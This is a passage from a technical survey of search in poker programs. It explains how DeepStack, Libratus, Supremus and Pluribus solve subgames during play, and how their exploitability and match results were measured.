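In flop and turn hold'em, the solver could always reach the end of the hand. In full no-limit hold'em, two more betting rounds follow the flop, with many more bet sizes. A program has to either leave the early rounds to its blueprint, as Libratus did, or search only partway and estimate the values beyond that point, as DeepStack did. Errors in those estimates would add to exploitability, and the flop and turn experiments contain no such errors.

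The experiments also gave the program as much time as it needed. Brown and Sandholm recommend nested solving over translation only if there is time to solve the subgame, and a program in a real match must respond within seconds or minutes. The nested solving test had only one missing bet size, while an opponent in the full game can choose among thousands of amounts and bet several times in a hand.

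Poker also suits these methods because each player can hold at most 1,326 hands in any public situation, so a solver can list them all. In some other games, far too many private situations are consistent with the public information to list, so search needs different methods.

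## DeepStack: re-solving at every decision

Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) presented DeepStack, an agent that searches only part of the way to the end of the hand and uses neural networks to estimate what follows. DeepStack has no blueprint. Each time it must act, it solves a new subgame, plays one action from the solution and discards the rest. Its developers call this continual re-solving.

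### What DeepStack stores between actions

Burch and colleagues had used re-solving to recover part of an existing strategy. Re-solving requires the player's own range at the start of the subgame and a limit on what the opponent can win with each possible hand. DeepStack never has a complete strategy, but each solution supplies the range and limits for the next one. Between decisions it stores only its own range and the opponent's counterfactual values, which serve as the limits.

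At the start of a hand, DeepStack's range is uniform, and the opponent's values are the same solver's estimates of what each starting hand is worth. After that, DeepStack follows three rules.

1. When DeepStack has to act, it solves the subgame and chooses an action at random with the probabilities in the solution. It replaces the opponent's values with those that the solution gives for this action. It also updates its own range by Bayes' rule.
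2. When new public cards appear, it replaces the opponent's values with those that the last solution gave for these cards. It removes from its own range all hands that contain one of them.
3. When the opponent acts, it changes nothing.

The third rule makes action translation unnecessary. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the opponent is about to act. In DeepStack's last solution, the opponent can win at most 120 chips from here with a strong hand and 10 with a weak one. The opponent bets 170, which that solution did not include. DeepStack now solves the subgame that begins after this bet, with the real pot of 270 chips, and lets the opponent opt out for 120 with the strong hand or 10 with the weak one. If DeepStack can hold each hand to its limit, betting 170 earns the opponent no more than the best action already did, so exploitability does not rise.

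Strictly, the limit should be the value of the action the opponent took, which may be lower than the value of their best action. Moravčík and colleagues proved that the looser limit does no harm, because a best responder would have taken the best action anyway. The method can still fail if the missing bet is better for the opponent than every action the solver included, since DeepStack may then be unable to meet the limits. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* considers this a small risk in practice as long as the solver includes a few good bets.

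DeepStack does not need the opponent's range either. In the enlarged subgame, the opponent may be dealt any hand and chooses with each one whether to enter or opt out. The hands worth entering with form a suitable range, regardless of how the real opponent played earlier.

However, the solver may need many iterations to find this range, so for the first action of each round, where the subgame is largest, DeepStack speeds up the search with an estimate from its previous solution. If the opponent has already acted in the round, the solver deals the opponent's hands from a mixture of 90% estimated range and 10% uniform range. Every hand remains possible and the opponent can still opt out, so the guarantee holds. If DeepStack acts first, the solver instead forces the opponent to enter the subgame 90% of the time with a hand from the estimated range. This loses the guarantee if the estimate is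 wrong.

### Values beyond the lookahead

A chess program can stop searching at a position and use a single number for its value, but in poker the value of a hand depends on both players' ranges. The second-best possible hand is worth a lot against an opponent who often bluffs and little against one who bets only the best hand. The ranges at the search horizon also change during solving, because each iteration of CFR updates the strategies that lead there.

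DeepStack's counterfactual value networks therefore take the ranges as inputs, along with the public cards and the size of the pot relative to the stacks. They return a value for every hand of each player, as a fraction of the pot. The solver queries them again at every iteration. Each network has seven hidden layers of 500 units. The flop and turn networks receive probabilities for 1,000 groups of hands with similar strength and prospects, rather than for individual hands. This grouping resembles card abstraction, but it affects only the estimates at the horizon. DeepStack still distinguishes all its hands when it chooses an action.

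The two players' average values, each weighted by that player's range, should sum to zero, but the network's raw outputs may not satisfy this, so a final step corrects them. Suppose the averages are 0.30 of the pot for one player and −0.20 for the other, which sum to 0.10. The program subtracts half of this sum, 0.05, from every value for both players, and the averages become 0.25 and −0.25.

The developers trained the networks from the end of the game backwards.

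| Network | Training situations | Source of the target values | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 10 million | solving to the end of the hand | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Flop | 1 million | solving to the end of the round, with the turn network beyond it | 0.008 | 0.034 |
| Pre-flop (auxiliary) | 10 million | averaging the flop network over all 22,100 flops | 0.000053 | 0.000055 |

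The losses measure prediction error relative to the pot, and the validation losses come from situations the network did not see in training. The flop network had a tenth as many examples as the turn network, and its validation loss was four times its training loss. Moravčík and colleagues note that these losses may overstate the true error, because some situations have several equilibria with different values and a network may have learned a different one from the solver's.

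The training situations had random cards, random pot sizes and artificial ranges. To generate a range, the program ordered the hands by strength, split them into a weaker and a stronger half, and divided the probability between the halves at random. It then did the same within each half, down to single hands. Many of these ranges would never occur in sensible play, but CFR may produce strange ranges before it reaches a solution, and the network has to give reasonable values for those too.

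Solving the turn situations took over 175 core-years on 6,144 processor cores, and solving the flop situations took half a GPU-year on 20 GPUs. Like the programs with a blueprint, DeepStack relies heavily on computation before play, but it stores estimates of what hands are worth instead of storing actions. Its play depends on the quality of those estimates. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) reports that in three games, depth-limited CFR reached low exploitability if and only if its value network was nearly optimal.

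### Sparse trees and a few seconds per action

Even with a limit of four actions, the lookahead from the start of the game has up to 10¹⁷ decision points. To reduce this to about 10⁷, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes. For its own next action on the flop or turn, it considers folding, calling, betting half the pot, betting the pot and going all-in. On the river, it also considers betting twice the pot. For the opponent's reply on the flop or turn, it considers only folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in.

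Before the flop and on the flop, the search stops at the end of the round, and the networks estimate the value of the play that follows. On the turn, DeepStack solves to the end of the hand but groups hands into buckets for the river. On the river, it solves the rest of the hand without a network. Each solve runs 1,000 iterations of a CFR variant, or 2,000 on the river, and takes less than five seconds on one consumer graphics card. In its matches against people, DeepStack averaged 3.0 seconds per action and its opponents averaged 15.4, although some of them were playing several games at once.

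To choose the bet sizes, the developers solved 100 random river situations with nine sizes and 4,000 iterations, and compared smaller trees with the result. A tree with only pot-sized and all-in bets had an absolute error of 25.5 mbb/g in its counterfactual values. The tree with all nine sizes, solved for the usual 1,000 iterations, had an error of 18.1 but was nine times as large. The choice of size mattered more than the number of sizes. In the smaller tree, replacing the pot-sized bet with a bet of twice the pot raised the error to 64.8, and adding a half-pot bet instead raised it to 41.4.

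### The theorem and its conditions

Moravčík and colleagues proved that the exploitability of continual re-solving is less than

k₁ × ε + k₂ / √T,

where ε is a bound on the error of the value function, T is the number of CFR iterations in each solve, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The error bound must hold for all the ranges that the solver tries. In each case, the estimated values must lie within ε of those in some equilibrium of the subgame, adding up the errors over all hands.

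The detailed version in the appendix shows how errors accumulate over a hand. The initial solution of the game is exploitable for at most k/√T + jε, where k and j are again constants of the game. Each re-solve then adds two errors. The limits it takes over from the last solution may be wrong by up to ε, and the new solution is itself inexact by up to k/√T + jε. Since j is at least 1, each re-solve adds at most k/√T + 2jε. After d re-solves, the total is at most

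(d + 1) × k/√T + (2d + 1) × jε.

More iterations shrink only the first term, so within this bound longer search during play cannot make up for a poor value function.

The theorem assumes that the solver considers every legal action, so it does not apply to DeepStack's sparse trees, as Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge. The buckets on the river and the forced entries also depart from the procedure the theorem covers.

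DeepStack also departs from the theorem in the limits it stores. The theorem requires them to be what a best responder could win against the last solution, but DeepStack stores what the opponent won in the solver's self-play, which is slightly less. The developers had no proof that this substitution is sound, though preliminary tests in smaller games suggested that it generally makes the strategy less exploitable. This may be because every inexact solution lets a best responder win a little extra. Best-response limits would carry this surplus into the next solve, whereas the lower self-play values partly cancel it.

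The theorem therefore explains why better networks and more iterations should reduce exploitability, but it does not quantify the exploitability of the agent that actually played.

### Whether a searching agent has an exploitability

The definition of exploitability assumes a fixed strategy. DeepStack never stores one, but Moravčík and colleagues argue that it still has one because its computation is deterministic. The same cards and betting always lead to the same action probabilities, from which DeepStack draws an action at random. In principle, one could run the solver at every decision point, record the probabilities in a table and compute a best response to the table.

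Such a table can be misleading for other searching agents. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a game called Coordinated Matching Pennies. Player 1 secretly picks heads or tails. A public chance event then puts player 2 in situation s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and player 2 also picks heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the picks match and loses 1 if they don't. Let p and q be the probabilities that player 2 picks heads in s₁ and s₂. Player 1 wins p + q − 1 on average by picking heads and 1 − p − q by picking tails, so player 2 plays an equilibrium strategy whenever p + q = 1.

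An algorithm for player 2 could pick heads in whichever situation it meets first and tails in the other, then repeat these choices in all later games. Querying it in both situations gives a table with one heads and one tails, which has an exploitability of zero. But an opponent who picks heads in the first game is certain to win it. From the second game on, the algorithm's choices are balanced, so its average loss over k games is 1/k.

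Šustr and colleagues therefore propose a measure for agents whose play may change from game to game. An algorithm is ε-sound if, over any number of games and against any opponent, its average result is at least as good as that of some ε-equilibrium strategy. For an agent with a fixed strategy, this reduces to ordinary exploitability. Soundness is hard to check directly because the opponent's best response has to cover the whole series of games, and the number of possible series grows exponentially with the number of games. They instead define three levels of consistency with an equilibrium.

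- Local consistency means that each choice, taken alone, agrees with some ε-equilibrium. This guarantees nothing in games with hidden information. In the example, p = 1 belongs to the equilibrium (1, 0) and q = 1/2 to the equilibrium (1/2, 1/2), but a player who combines them loses 0.5 per game.
- Global consistency means that all the choices made so far agree with a single ε-equilibrium. The agent may lose more than ε per game at first, but the average excess shrinks towards zero as play continues.
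- Strong global consistency means that the agent follows one ε-equilibrium from the start, even if nobody knows which. Such an agent is ε-sound, and the table gives its true exploitability.

Šustr and colleagues class DeepStack as strongly globally consistent because safe re-solving keeps reconstructing the same equilibrium, using stored values as limits. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, for example, suppose the initial solution is p = 1 and q = 0. Player 1's stored values in s₁ are then 1 for heads and −1 for tails. If player 2 re-solves on reaching s₁ and must not let either value rise, the only solution is p = 1. If the initial solution had been p = q = 1/2, both limits would be zero and the solver would return p = 1/2.

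An agent without such limits can play a highly exploitable strategy. Online Outcome Sampling, a search algorithm from 2015, runs a sampling version of CFR on the whole game but concentrates on the current situation. Its developers had presented it as converging to equilibrium with more search time. Šustr and colleagues emulated it in Coordinated Matching Pennies, with starting values that steered the runs in s₁ and s₂ towards different equilibria. After a million iterations, each run's strategy was exploitable for only about 0.001, but the combined strategy that the algorithm would play was exploitable for 0.17.

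So it is meaningful to ask how exploitable DeepStack is. However, the classification doesn't specify the size of ε, and a full table for no-limit hold'em is infeasible to compute.

### Local best response against DeepStack

The developers therefore used LBR, the exploiter that looks only one action ahead. The table gives LBR's winnings against DeepStack, and against Slumbot for comparison, in mbb/g under four settings.

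| LBR's actions before the turn | LBR's actions on turn and river | Against DeepStack | Against Slumbot 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | Fold, call | −428 ± 87 | 522 ± 50 |
| Call only | Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | −383 ± 219 | 4,020 ± 115 |
| Call only | 56 bets | −775 ± 255 | 3,763 ± 104 |
| Call only pre-flop, 56 bets on the flop | Fold, call | −602 ± 214 | 1,227 ± 79 |

LBR lost to DeepStack in every setting. The setting in the last row targets the flop, where DeepStack depends most on its networks for values through the end of the hand. In this setting, Hyperborean 2014, Slumbot and Act1 each lost between 847 and 1,227 mbb/g, while DeepStack won 602 mbb/g.

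The developers also tested different sets of bets for DeepStack to consider for its own next action. LBR lost 479 mbb/g when DeepStack considered only pot-sized and all-in bets, 383 with the default sizes and 406 with a larger selection. Each margin of error was over 200, so the differences are too small to rank the three versions.

These results don't set an upper bound on DeepStack's exploitability, since LBR gives only a lower bound. LBR also lost to Full Cards until LBR used unfamiliar bets. DeepStack beat LBR even with the 56 bet sizes that exposed Full Cards, which is good evidence that unfamiliar bets do not hurt DeepStack in the same way. But a player who plans several actions ahead might still find weaknesses. Moravčík and colleagues similarly conclude that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than earlier programs or finding its flaws takes a more sophisticated search.

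### The match against professionals

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 self-described professional players from 17 countries. Each had four weeks in November and December 2016 to play 3,000 hands against DeepStack online. Eleven players finished, and the best three of them won prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. The 33 players played 44,852 hands in total.

Over so few hands, luck can easily hide differences in skill. The program Claudico lost to professionals by 91 mbb/g in 2015, but the result was not statistically significant even after 80,000 hands. The DeepStack study therefore used AIVAT, a two-part method that removes much of the luck from the results.

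The first part corrects for chance events. Suppose DeepStack's value function estimates a situation at 20 chips on average over all possible river cards, and at 90 chips after the actual card is dealt. AIVAT treats the 70-chip difference as luck and subtracts it from DeepStack's result. These corrections average zero over all possible cards, so they do not favour either side even if the value function is inaccurate. AIVAT corrects for DeepStack's own random choices in the same way, because their probabilities are known.

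The second part relies on players being unable to see each other's cards. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) explains that the other players would have acted the same whatever private cards a given player had held. AIVAT can therefore average the result over the hands that DeepStack might have played the same way, instead of counting only the one it held.

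The original paper, *AIVAT* (2016), reports that the method cut the standard deviation to a third, so a tenth as many hands give the same statistical certainty. In the DeepStack study, the method cut the standard deviation by 85%, so by the same reasoning less than a fortieth as many hands are needed.

DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/g in chips and 486 ± 40 after the AIVAT adjustment. The eleven players who finished lost 394 mbb/g on average, and the loss was statistically significant for all but Martin Sturc, who came first. He won 515 mbb/g in chips, but his expected result under AIVAT was a loss of 70 ± 119.

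A win rate of 486 mbb/g is almost ten times what a professional hopes to win, and it probably reflects the opponents' weak play as much as DeepStack's strength. Two of the eleven finishers lost about 1,000 mbb/g, more than if they had folded every hand. By the published results, the 22 players who dropped out lost about 740 on average, almost exactly what they would have lost by always folding. The best six finishers lost between 70 and 212. In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Ryan Zarick and colleagues examined the published hands and found that many opponents had played far from what professionals and poker programs consider sound. Most participants also had little to gain, since only three could win a prize.

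The study shows convincingly that DeepStack could beat these players, but it is a weak test of exploitability. Unlike LBR, the players had no access to DeepStack's action probabilities, and they had little time in 3,000 hands to find and exploit a subtle weakness.

### Reimplementations and Supremus

DeepStack's developers published a teaching version for Leduc hold'em. According to *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), they did not publish the training code or the trained networks for no-limit hold'em. Other groups had to rebuild the agent to test it further.

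Zarick and colleagues closely followed the published description of DeepStack. Their flop and turn networks had slightly lower errors on new situations than the originals. On the turn, their version stopped at the river and used an additional network, because the original paper did not describe its river buckets in detail. The two agents folded at similar rates on the first action of a hand. When LBR could only fold or call, the reimplementation won 536 ± 68 mbb/g from it, and the original won 428.

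It then played 150,000 hands against Slumbot, which uses a stored strategy without any search, and lost 63 ± 40 mbb/g. The 40 is one standard error, so the true result could be close to even. LBR had found no weakness in this agent but had won thousands of mbb/g from an earlier Slumbot. An agent can be much harder for LBR to exploit than another program and still fail to beat that program.

Li and colleagues built a second version, using 120 graphics processors for several weeks to generate the training data. They report results similar to Zarick's group, which makes a simple programming error a less likely explanation for the poor performance against Slumbot.

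Zarick and colleagues then improved the method and called the result Supremus. It still re-solves at every decision, but it has a network for the end of every round before the river and considers more bet sizes. They trained the flop network on 5 million situations and the turn network on 20 million. The flop network's validation loss was 0.011, about a third of DeepStack's. Supremus's solver completes 1,000 iterations on the flop in 0.8 seconds, over six times faster than DeepStack with the same bet sizes.

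| Agent | Against Slumbot (mbb/g) | Against LBR with fold and call (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack reimplementation | −63 ± 40 | 536 ± 68 |
| Supremus | 176 ± 44 | 951 ± 96 |

The second column shows only that LBR plays worse against Supremus than against DeepStack. Zarick and colleagues interpret this as evidence that Supremus is less exploitable, but neither result gives a positive lower bound. The Slumbot column is more informative about playing strength. DeepStack and Supremus both search at every decision, yet their results differ by 239 mbb/g, so the accuracy of the networks, the number of iterations and the choice of bets evidently matter a great deal. The group played only the complete version of Supremus against Slumbot, so we don't know how much each improvement contributed.

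## Libratus: a precomputed strategy with nested subgame solving

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which plays the first two betting rounds mostly from a stored strategy and starts solving on the turn, whereas DeepStack solves from the first round. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that solving so early in real time would require heavy abstraction, while their stored strategy already distinguishes every hand in those rounds. Libratus has three parts, none of which uses a neural network: the stored strategy, called the blueprint; a solver that runs during the hand; and a self-improver that extended the blueprint overnight during a match.

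### The blueprint

According to Brown and Sandholm's short companion paper, *Libratus*, the abstraction shrinks no-limit hold'em from 10¹⁶¹ decision points to about 10¹². It does not group hands before the flop or on the flop. On the turn, it groups 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million buckets, or about 22 per bucket. On the river, it groups 2.4 billion into 1.25 million, or about 1,900 per bucket.

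The developers chose most of the bet sizes, which are simple fractions or multiples of the pot, by looking at what the best competition programs had bet. An optimization algorithm picked some of the sizes for the first few actions. The abstraction includes more bet sizes for the opponent than for Libratus, so that fewer of the opponent's real bets need translation.

The developers solved this game with Monte Carlo CFR, a version of CFR that samples hands instead of going through the whole tree.

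1. The program deals a hand and picks one player as the traverser.
2. At the traverser's decisions, it tries every action. At the other player's decisions, it samples one action from the current strategy.
3. It passes the results back up the tree and updates the regrets at the traverser's decisions, as in ordinary CFR.
4. The players swap roles for the next hand.

Libratus's version also skips actions that have done badly. In roughly the second half of the run, an action whose regret R has fallen below a negative threshold C is explored only with probability

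K / (K + C − R),

where K is a positive constant. If the regret is K below the threshold, the program explores the action half the time, and if it is 9K below, one time in ten. A minimum probability keeps every action in play. The skipping made the algorithm about three times faster.

It also improved the buckets' strategies. All the hands in a bucket share one strategy, so the best play for each hand affects that strategy, even if a sensible player would have folded the hand long before. When the program stops exploring the bad actions that lead to such situations, those hands no longer affect the strategy for the hands that do occur.

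### Solving from the turn onwards

Libratus uses the blueprint's strategy for the last two rounds only to estimate what each hand is worth. When play reaches the turn, it solves the rest of the game, treating every hand separately and using a dense set of bet sizes. It does the same earlier if no further bets are possible, such as when the opponent has gone all-in. Each time the opponent bets, Libratus builds and solves a new subgame that starts after the actual bet.

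The opt-out payoffs in these later subgames come from Libratus's previous solution, increased by the opponent's gifts. Brown and Sandholm illustrate a gift with a seven and a two of different suits, considered the worst starting hand. A good player folds it at once, so Libratus can let it earn slightly more on the turn in return for defending better against more likely hands.

The first solve on the turn is an exception, where Libratus uses unsafe solving because it does well in some situations and needs less precomputed information. But unsafe solving made one blueprint far more exploitable in Brown and Sandholm's small games. An error in the first solve can also persist for the rest of the hand, because the later, safe solves build on it.

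At the first solve of each hand, Libratus also picks a random percentage between 0 and 8 and makes all its bet sizes larger or smaller by that amount. Opponents therefore cannot study its replies to one fixed set of sizes.

### The self-improver

Libratus still has to translate unfamiliar bets in the first two rounds into sizes its blueprint includes. The blueprint has many bet sizes there, which keeps the rounding errors small, but an opponent can look for the widest gaps between sizes. The self-improver fills those gaps, using opponents' bets to choose which sizes to add.

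After each day of the match against professionals, Libratus ranked the bet sizes they had used in the first round, ranking highest those that were used often and were far from any size in the blueprint. It chose three each night, about as many as it could solve to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours. If a solution had converged by morning, Libratus added the new bet, along with the replies to it, to the blueprint.

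The self-improver did this in two ways. In one, the solver let the opponent choose between the new bet and a standard one, so the solution determined which hands would make the new bet. In the other, it left out the standard bet. The resulting reply is right only if the opponent uses the new size most of the time, so Libratus used it only against players who did. Brown and Sandholm concede that the second method could be seen as riskier and even exploitative. Otherwise, the self-improver did not model individual opponents. It computed equilibrium replies to the new bets, and those replies were equally valid against anyone who made the bets.

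### Compute before and during play

Libratus used about 25 million core-hours in total on Bridges, a supercomputer at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center.

| Purpose | Core-hours |
|---|---|
| Exploratory experiments and evaluation | 13 million |
| Blueprint | 6 million |
| Nested subgame solving | 3 million |
| Self-improver | 3 million |

Computing the blueprint took somewhat less than the 900 core-years (7.9 million core-hours) used for Cepheus. The blueprint and the self-improver ran on 196 of the machine's nodes. Each node had 28 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, but Libratus used only 14 cores per node. The solver used 50 nodes per game. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center puts the total for the match at about 600 nodes.

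If all 3 million core-hours of nested solving went into the 120,000 hands of the match, the average was 25 core-hours per hand. On 50 nodes, that is about one minute per hand if the total counts all 28 cores in a node, or two minutes if it counts only 14. The solver may have run for less time than this, because the nodes probably stayed reserved while the human players were thinking. DeepStack needed only one consumer graphics card to play.

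### The match against four specialists

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay, Jimmy Chou and Jason Les, all specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em. The players competed in pairs with mirrored cards, so one received the cards that Libratus held against the other. Each was guaranteed $20,000 of a $200,000 prize pool. They split the remaining $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four, so each had a reason to keep trying even when the team was far behind.

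Libratus won 147 mbb/g. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/g. That calculation treats the hands as independent, although both sides changed their play during the match. The supercomputing center puts the chance of a result at least this lopsided higher, at 0.5%. Luck is an unlikely explanation by either figure.

All four players lost, but by very different amounts. Kim lost 85,649 chips and Les lost 880,087. With a big blind of 100 chips and 30,000 hands each, those losses are about 29 and 293 mbb/g. If the standard error for the whole match was 40 mbb/g, it was about 80 for a single player, so Kim's result alone is compatible with an even contest.

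DeepStack had won more than three times as much from its human opponents, but Libratus's opponents were stronger and spent 20 days working together to find its weaknesses. Libratus's match was therefore a more demanding test, though the players still had to infer its strategy from its play. The self-improver also changed that strategy from one day to the next, so the 147 mbb/g cannot be divided among the blueprint, the solver and the overnight additions.

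### Baby Tartanian8, with and without solving

Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus's blueprint with and without the solver in matches against their earlier program Baby Tartanian8. The table gives Libratus's winnings with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with postprocessing | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
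| Nested solving as in the human match | 63 ± 28 |

These win rates against one opponent don't measure exploitability. Without subgame solving, Libratus was about as strong as its predecessor, Baby Tartanian8. Nested solving improved the result by 71 mbb/g, with a margin of error of about 32 if the errors in the two matches were independent. For comparison, Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the competition by 12 ± 10 and 24 ± 20 mbb/g.

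Postprocessing means adjusting a finished strategy, for example by removing actions with very low probability. These actions often remain only because the solver stopped too early. Postprocessing helps a program against opponents that do not adapt, but Brown and Sandholm note that it also makes the program more predictable and thus more exploitable. The full Libratus did not use it in the last two rounds. Nested solving gained 45 mbb/g compared with the postprocessed blueprint, with a margin of error of about 35.

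The third version avoided all bets that Baby Tartanian8 had to translate, to test whether Libratus won merely by making them. It did about as well as the full version, so those bets were not the main source of Libratus's advantage. Baby Tartanian8 could still make bets that were missing from Libratus's abstraction, and the solver answered them directly. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain came from distinguishing every hand and how much came from replying to the actual bet.

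Libratus is only indirect evidence about neural agents. Brown and Sandholm point out that their solving methods work with any blueprint, so in principle a network could supply the starting strategy and the estimated values. But how much solving helps depends on what is wrong with the blueprint. Libratus's solver replaced a river strategy that treated about 1,900 hands alike. A network that receives the exact cards can play each hand differently, and its errors come from imperfect training. We can't tell from the matches how many of those errors a solver would correct.

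### No exploitability bound for the full system

Brown and Sandholm published neither an exploitability figure nor a numerical upper bound for Libratus in full no-limit hold'em. Their exact measurements come only from the shortened games.

The bound in their theorem for estimated payoffs depends on Δ, the largest error in the estimates, but nobody measured Δ for Libratus. Even if Δ were zero, any weakness in the first two rounds would remain, because the theorem treats the play before the subgames as fixed. It also doesn't cover the unsafe first solve or the limited set of bets in Libratus's subgames.

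Brown and Sandholm write in the companion paper that the solver guarantees a result no worse than the blueprint. But according to the longer paper, Libratus could in theory be more exploitable than the blueprint because it uses estimated payoffs. The evidence that solving made Libratus less exploitable therefore comes from the small games and from the failure of four professionals to find a profitable weakness in 20 days.

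### Where the 100,000-fold figure comes from

Brown later moved to OpenAI, where he has used poker to argue that AI systems should spend more computation on each answer. At the TED AI conference in October 2024, he said that giving a poker program 20 seconds to compute during a hand improved it as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

Brown did not identify the experiment in the talk, but his lecture slides for *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026) point to one. They include a chart on the importance of planning in poker, labelled as scaling in a medium-sized poker game, which he credits to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving*, his 2017 paper with Sandholm. That paper measures exploitability in flop and turn hold'em, where "size" means the number of buckets in the blueprint. If the claim is based on these results, it concerns exploitability in shortened games,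 not Libratus's win rates.

Extrapolating from the paper's results for turn hold'em gives a factor of about 100,000, though the paper does not state this number. All figures are in mbb/g, and the second row uses the method that did best in this game.

| | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 |
| With subgame solving | 113.3 | 83.2 | 70.7 |

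On average, ten times as many buckets divided the blueprint's exploitability by 1.41. With 2,000 buckets, solving divided it by 5.6. Since

log 5.6 / log 1.41 ≈ 5,

a larger blueprint would need five tenfold increases to achieve the same reduction, which makes it 100,000 times larger. Starting from 200 buckets, the same calculation gives about 180,000, and starting from 20,000 it gives about 44,000.

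However, this trend cannot continue that far. Turn hold'em has only 55 million hands to distinguish for each betting sequence on the turn, so a blueprint with 2,000 buckets would need to grow 28,000-fold to give every hand its own strategy. With enough iterations, its exploitability would then approach zero, far below the 83.2 that solving achieved. The blueprint must therefore need less than 28,000-fold growth to match solving.

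In flop hold'em, the benefit of solving can be compared with that of a larger blueprint without extrapolation. Solving with a 200-bucket blueprint reached an exploitability of 9.6 mbb/g in the small version of the game and 49.1 in the large one, while the 30,000-bucket blueprints reached 9.1 and 41.4 without solving. Solving therefore helped less than making the blueprint 150 times larger. It may be equivalent to a larger increase in size in full no-limit hold'em, where even a huge blueprint covers a tiny part of the game, but nobody has measured this.

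The 20 seconds do not come from these experiments either, because the solver had as much time as it needed. They may refer to Pluribus, Brown's next poker program. According to a first-person account on the website caihuaiguang, apparently a repost of Brown's words, Pluribus planned for 20 seconds or more per hand on 28 cores.

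## Pluribus: search in six-player poker

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit hold'em. Like Libratus, it has a blueprint and searches during play, but its search doesn't have to look ahead to the end of the hand. Brown and Sandholm first developed this kind of search for heads-up poker, where they could measure its exploitability. With six players, the guarantees that make exploitability meaningful no longer hold.

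### Equilibrium with more than two players

Suppose three players each secretly choose heads or tails. If all three match, nobody wins or loses. Otherwise, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, as is everyone choosing tails, because a player who switched alone would lose 2.

Now suppose player 1 follows the first equilibrium while players 2 and 3 follow the second. All three are using equilibrium strategies, but player 1 loses 2 every time and would do better to switch, so the combination is not an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, combining strategies from different equilibria always produces an equilibrium.

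Randomizing does not protect player 1 either. It is also an equilibrium for all three players to choose by tossing a fair coin, and each then averages zero. But if players 2 and 3 always choose heads while player 1 keeps tossing his coin, he is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 on average. No strategy guarantees him more, because the other two can both choose whichever side he picks less often. They might do this by accident or by agreement, and although poker forbids such agreements, an equilibrium strategy does not protect against them.

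Two-player exploitability compares a strategy's worst result with the value of the game, but no such value exists here. NashConv does extend to more players. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) defines it as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. NashConv is 0 when all three players choose heads, and 2 when player 1 chooses heads and the others choose tails. Player 1 plays the same strategy in both cases, so NashConv measures a combination of strategies and not the safety of any one of them.

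Even very small poker games can have several equilibria. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) reports three equilibria for a reduced version of a toy game in which each player holds one card. Equilibria are also hard to compute. According to Brown and Sandholm, the best complete algorithm for more than two players can handle only a few strategies per player. CFR keeps regret low in self-play and learns to avoid actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponents do, but its average strategy may not approach an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm therefore set the practical goal of consistently beating elite professionals.

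### Why one value per position is not enough

Libratus could solve to the end of the hand because it began solving on the turn and had only one opponent. With more players, solving from the flop to the end of the hand takes too much computation, so the search must stop earlier and estimate what happens after that point. DeepStack made these estimates with networks that take both players' ranges into account, which required a lot of computation to train. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) proposed a method that needs less computation and explained it with a modified version of rock-paper-scissors.

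In this version of rock-paper-scissors, if either player chooses scissors, the winner gains 2 points instead of 1 and the loser loses 2. Player 1 chooses first, and player 2 then chooses without seeing player 1's choice. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Each choice then scores an average of zero points. Rock, for example, loses 1 point to paper 40% of the time and wins 2 points against scissors 20% of the time.

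Suppose player 1 searches one move ahead and uses these equilibrium values for what follows. Rock, paper and scissors are all worth 0, so the search has no reason to prefer any strategy over another. In the slides for his thesis, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown considers a player who chooses rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. The search values this strategy at 0. But if player 2 always replies with paper, player 1 averages

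0.8 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.6.

The values are correct for equilibrium play, but the search wrongly assumes that player 2 will keep playing the same way whatever player 1 does.

The remedy is to let player 2 choose among several continuation strategies at the horizon. Player 2 must make the same choice in all positions that look the same to him, so he cannot pick the best reply to each gesture separately. Let r, p and s be the probabilities that player 1 chooses rock, paper and scissors. Player 1 then averages:

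- 2s − r if player 2 always chooses paper
- 2r − 2p if player 2 always chooses scissors
- p − 2s if player 2 always chooses rock.

To guarantee at least zero, player 1 must keep all three from being negative, which requires r ≤ 2s ≤ p ≤ r. So r, p and 2s are equal, and the only solution is 40/40/20.

The search result depends on which continuation strategies are available. If player 2 could choose only between the equilibrium mixture and "always paper", the search would reject 80/10/10 for player 1 but accept "always paper", which loses 2 to scissors.

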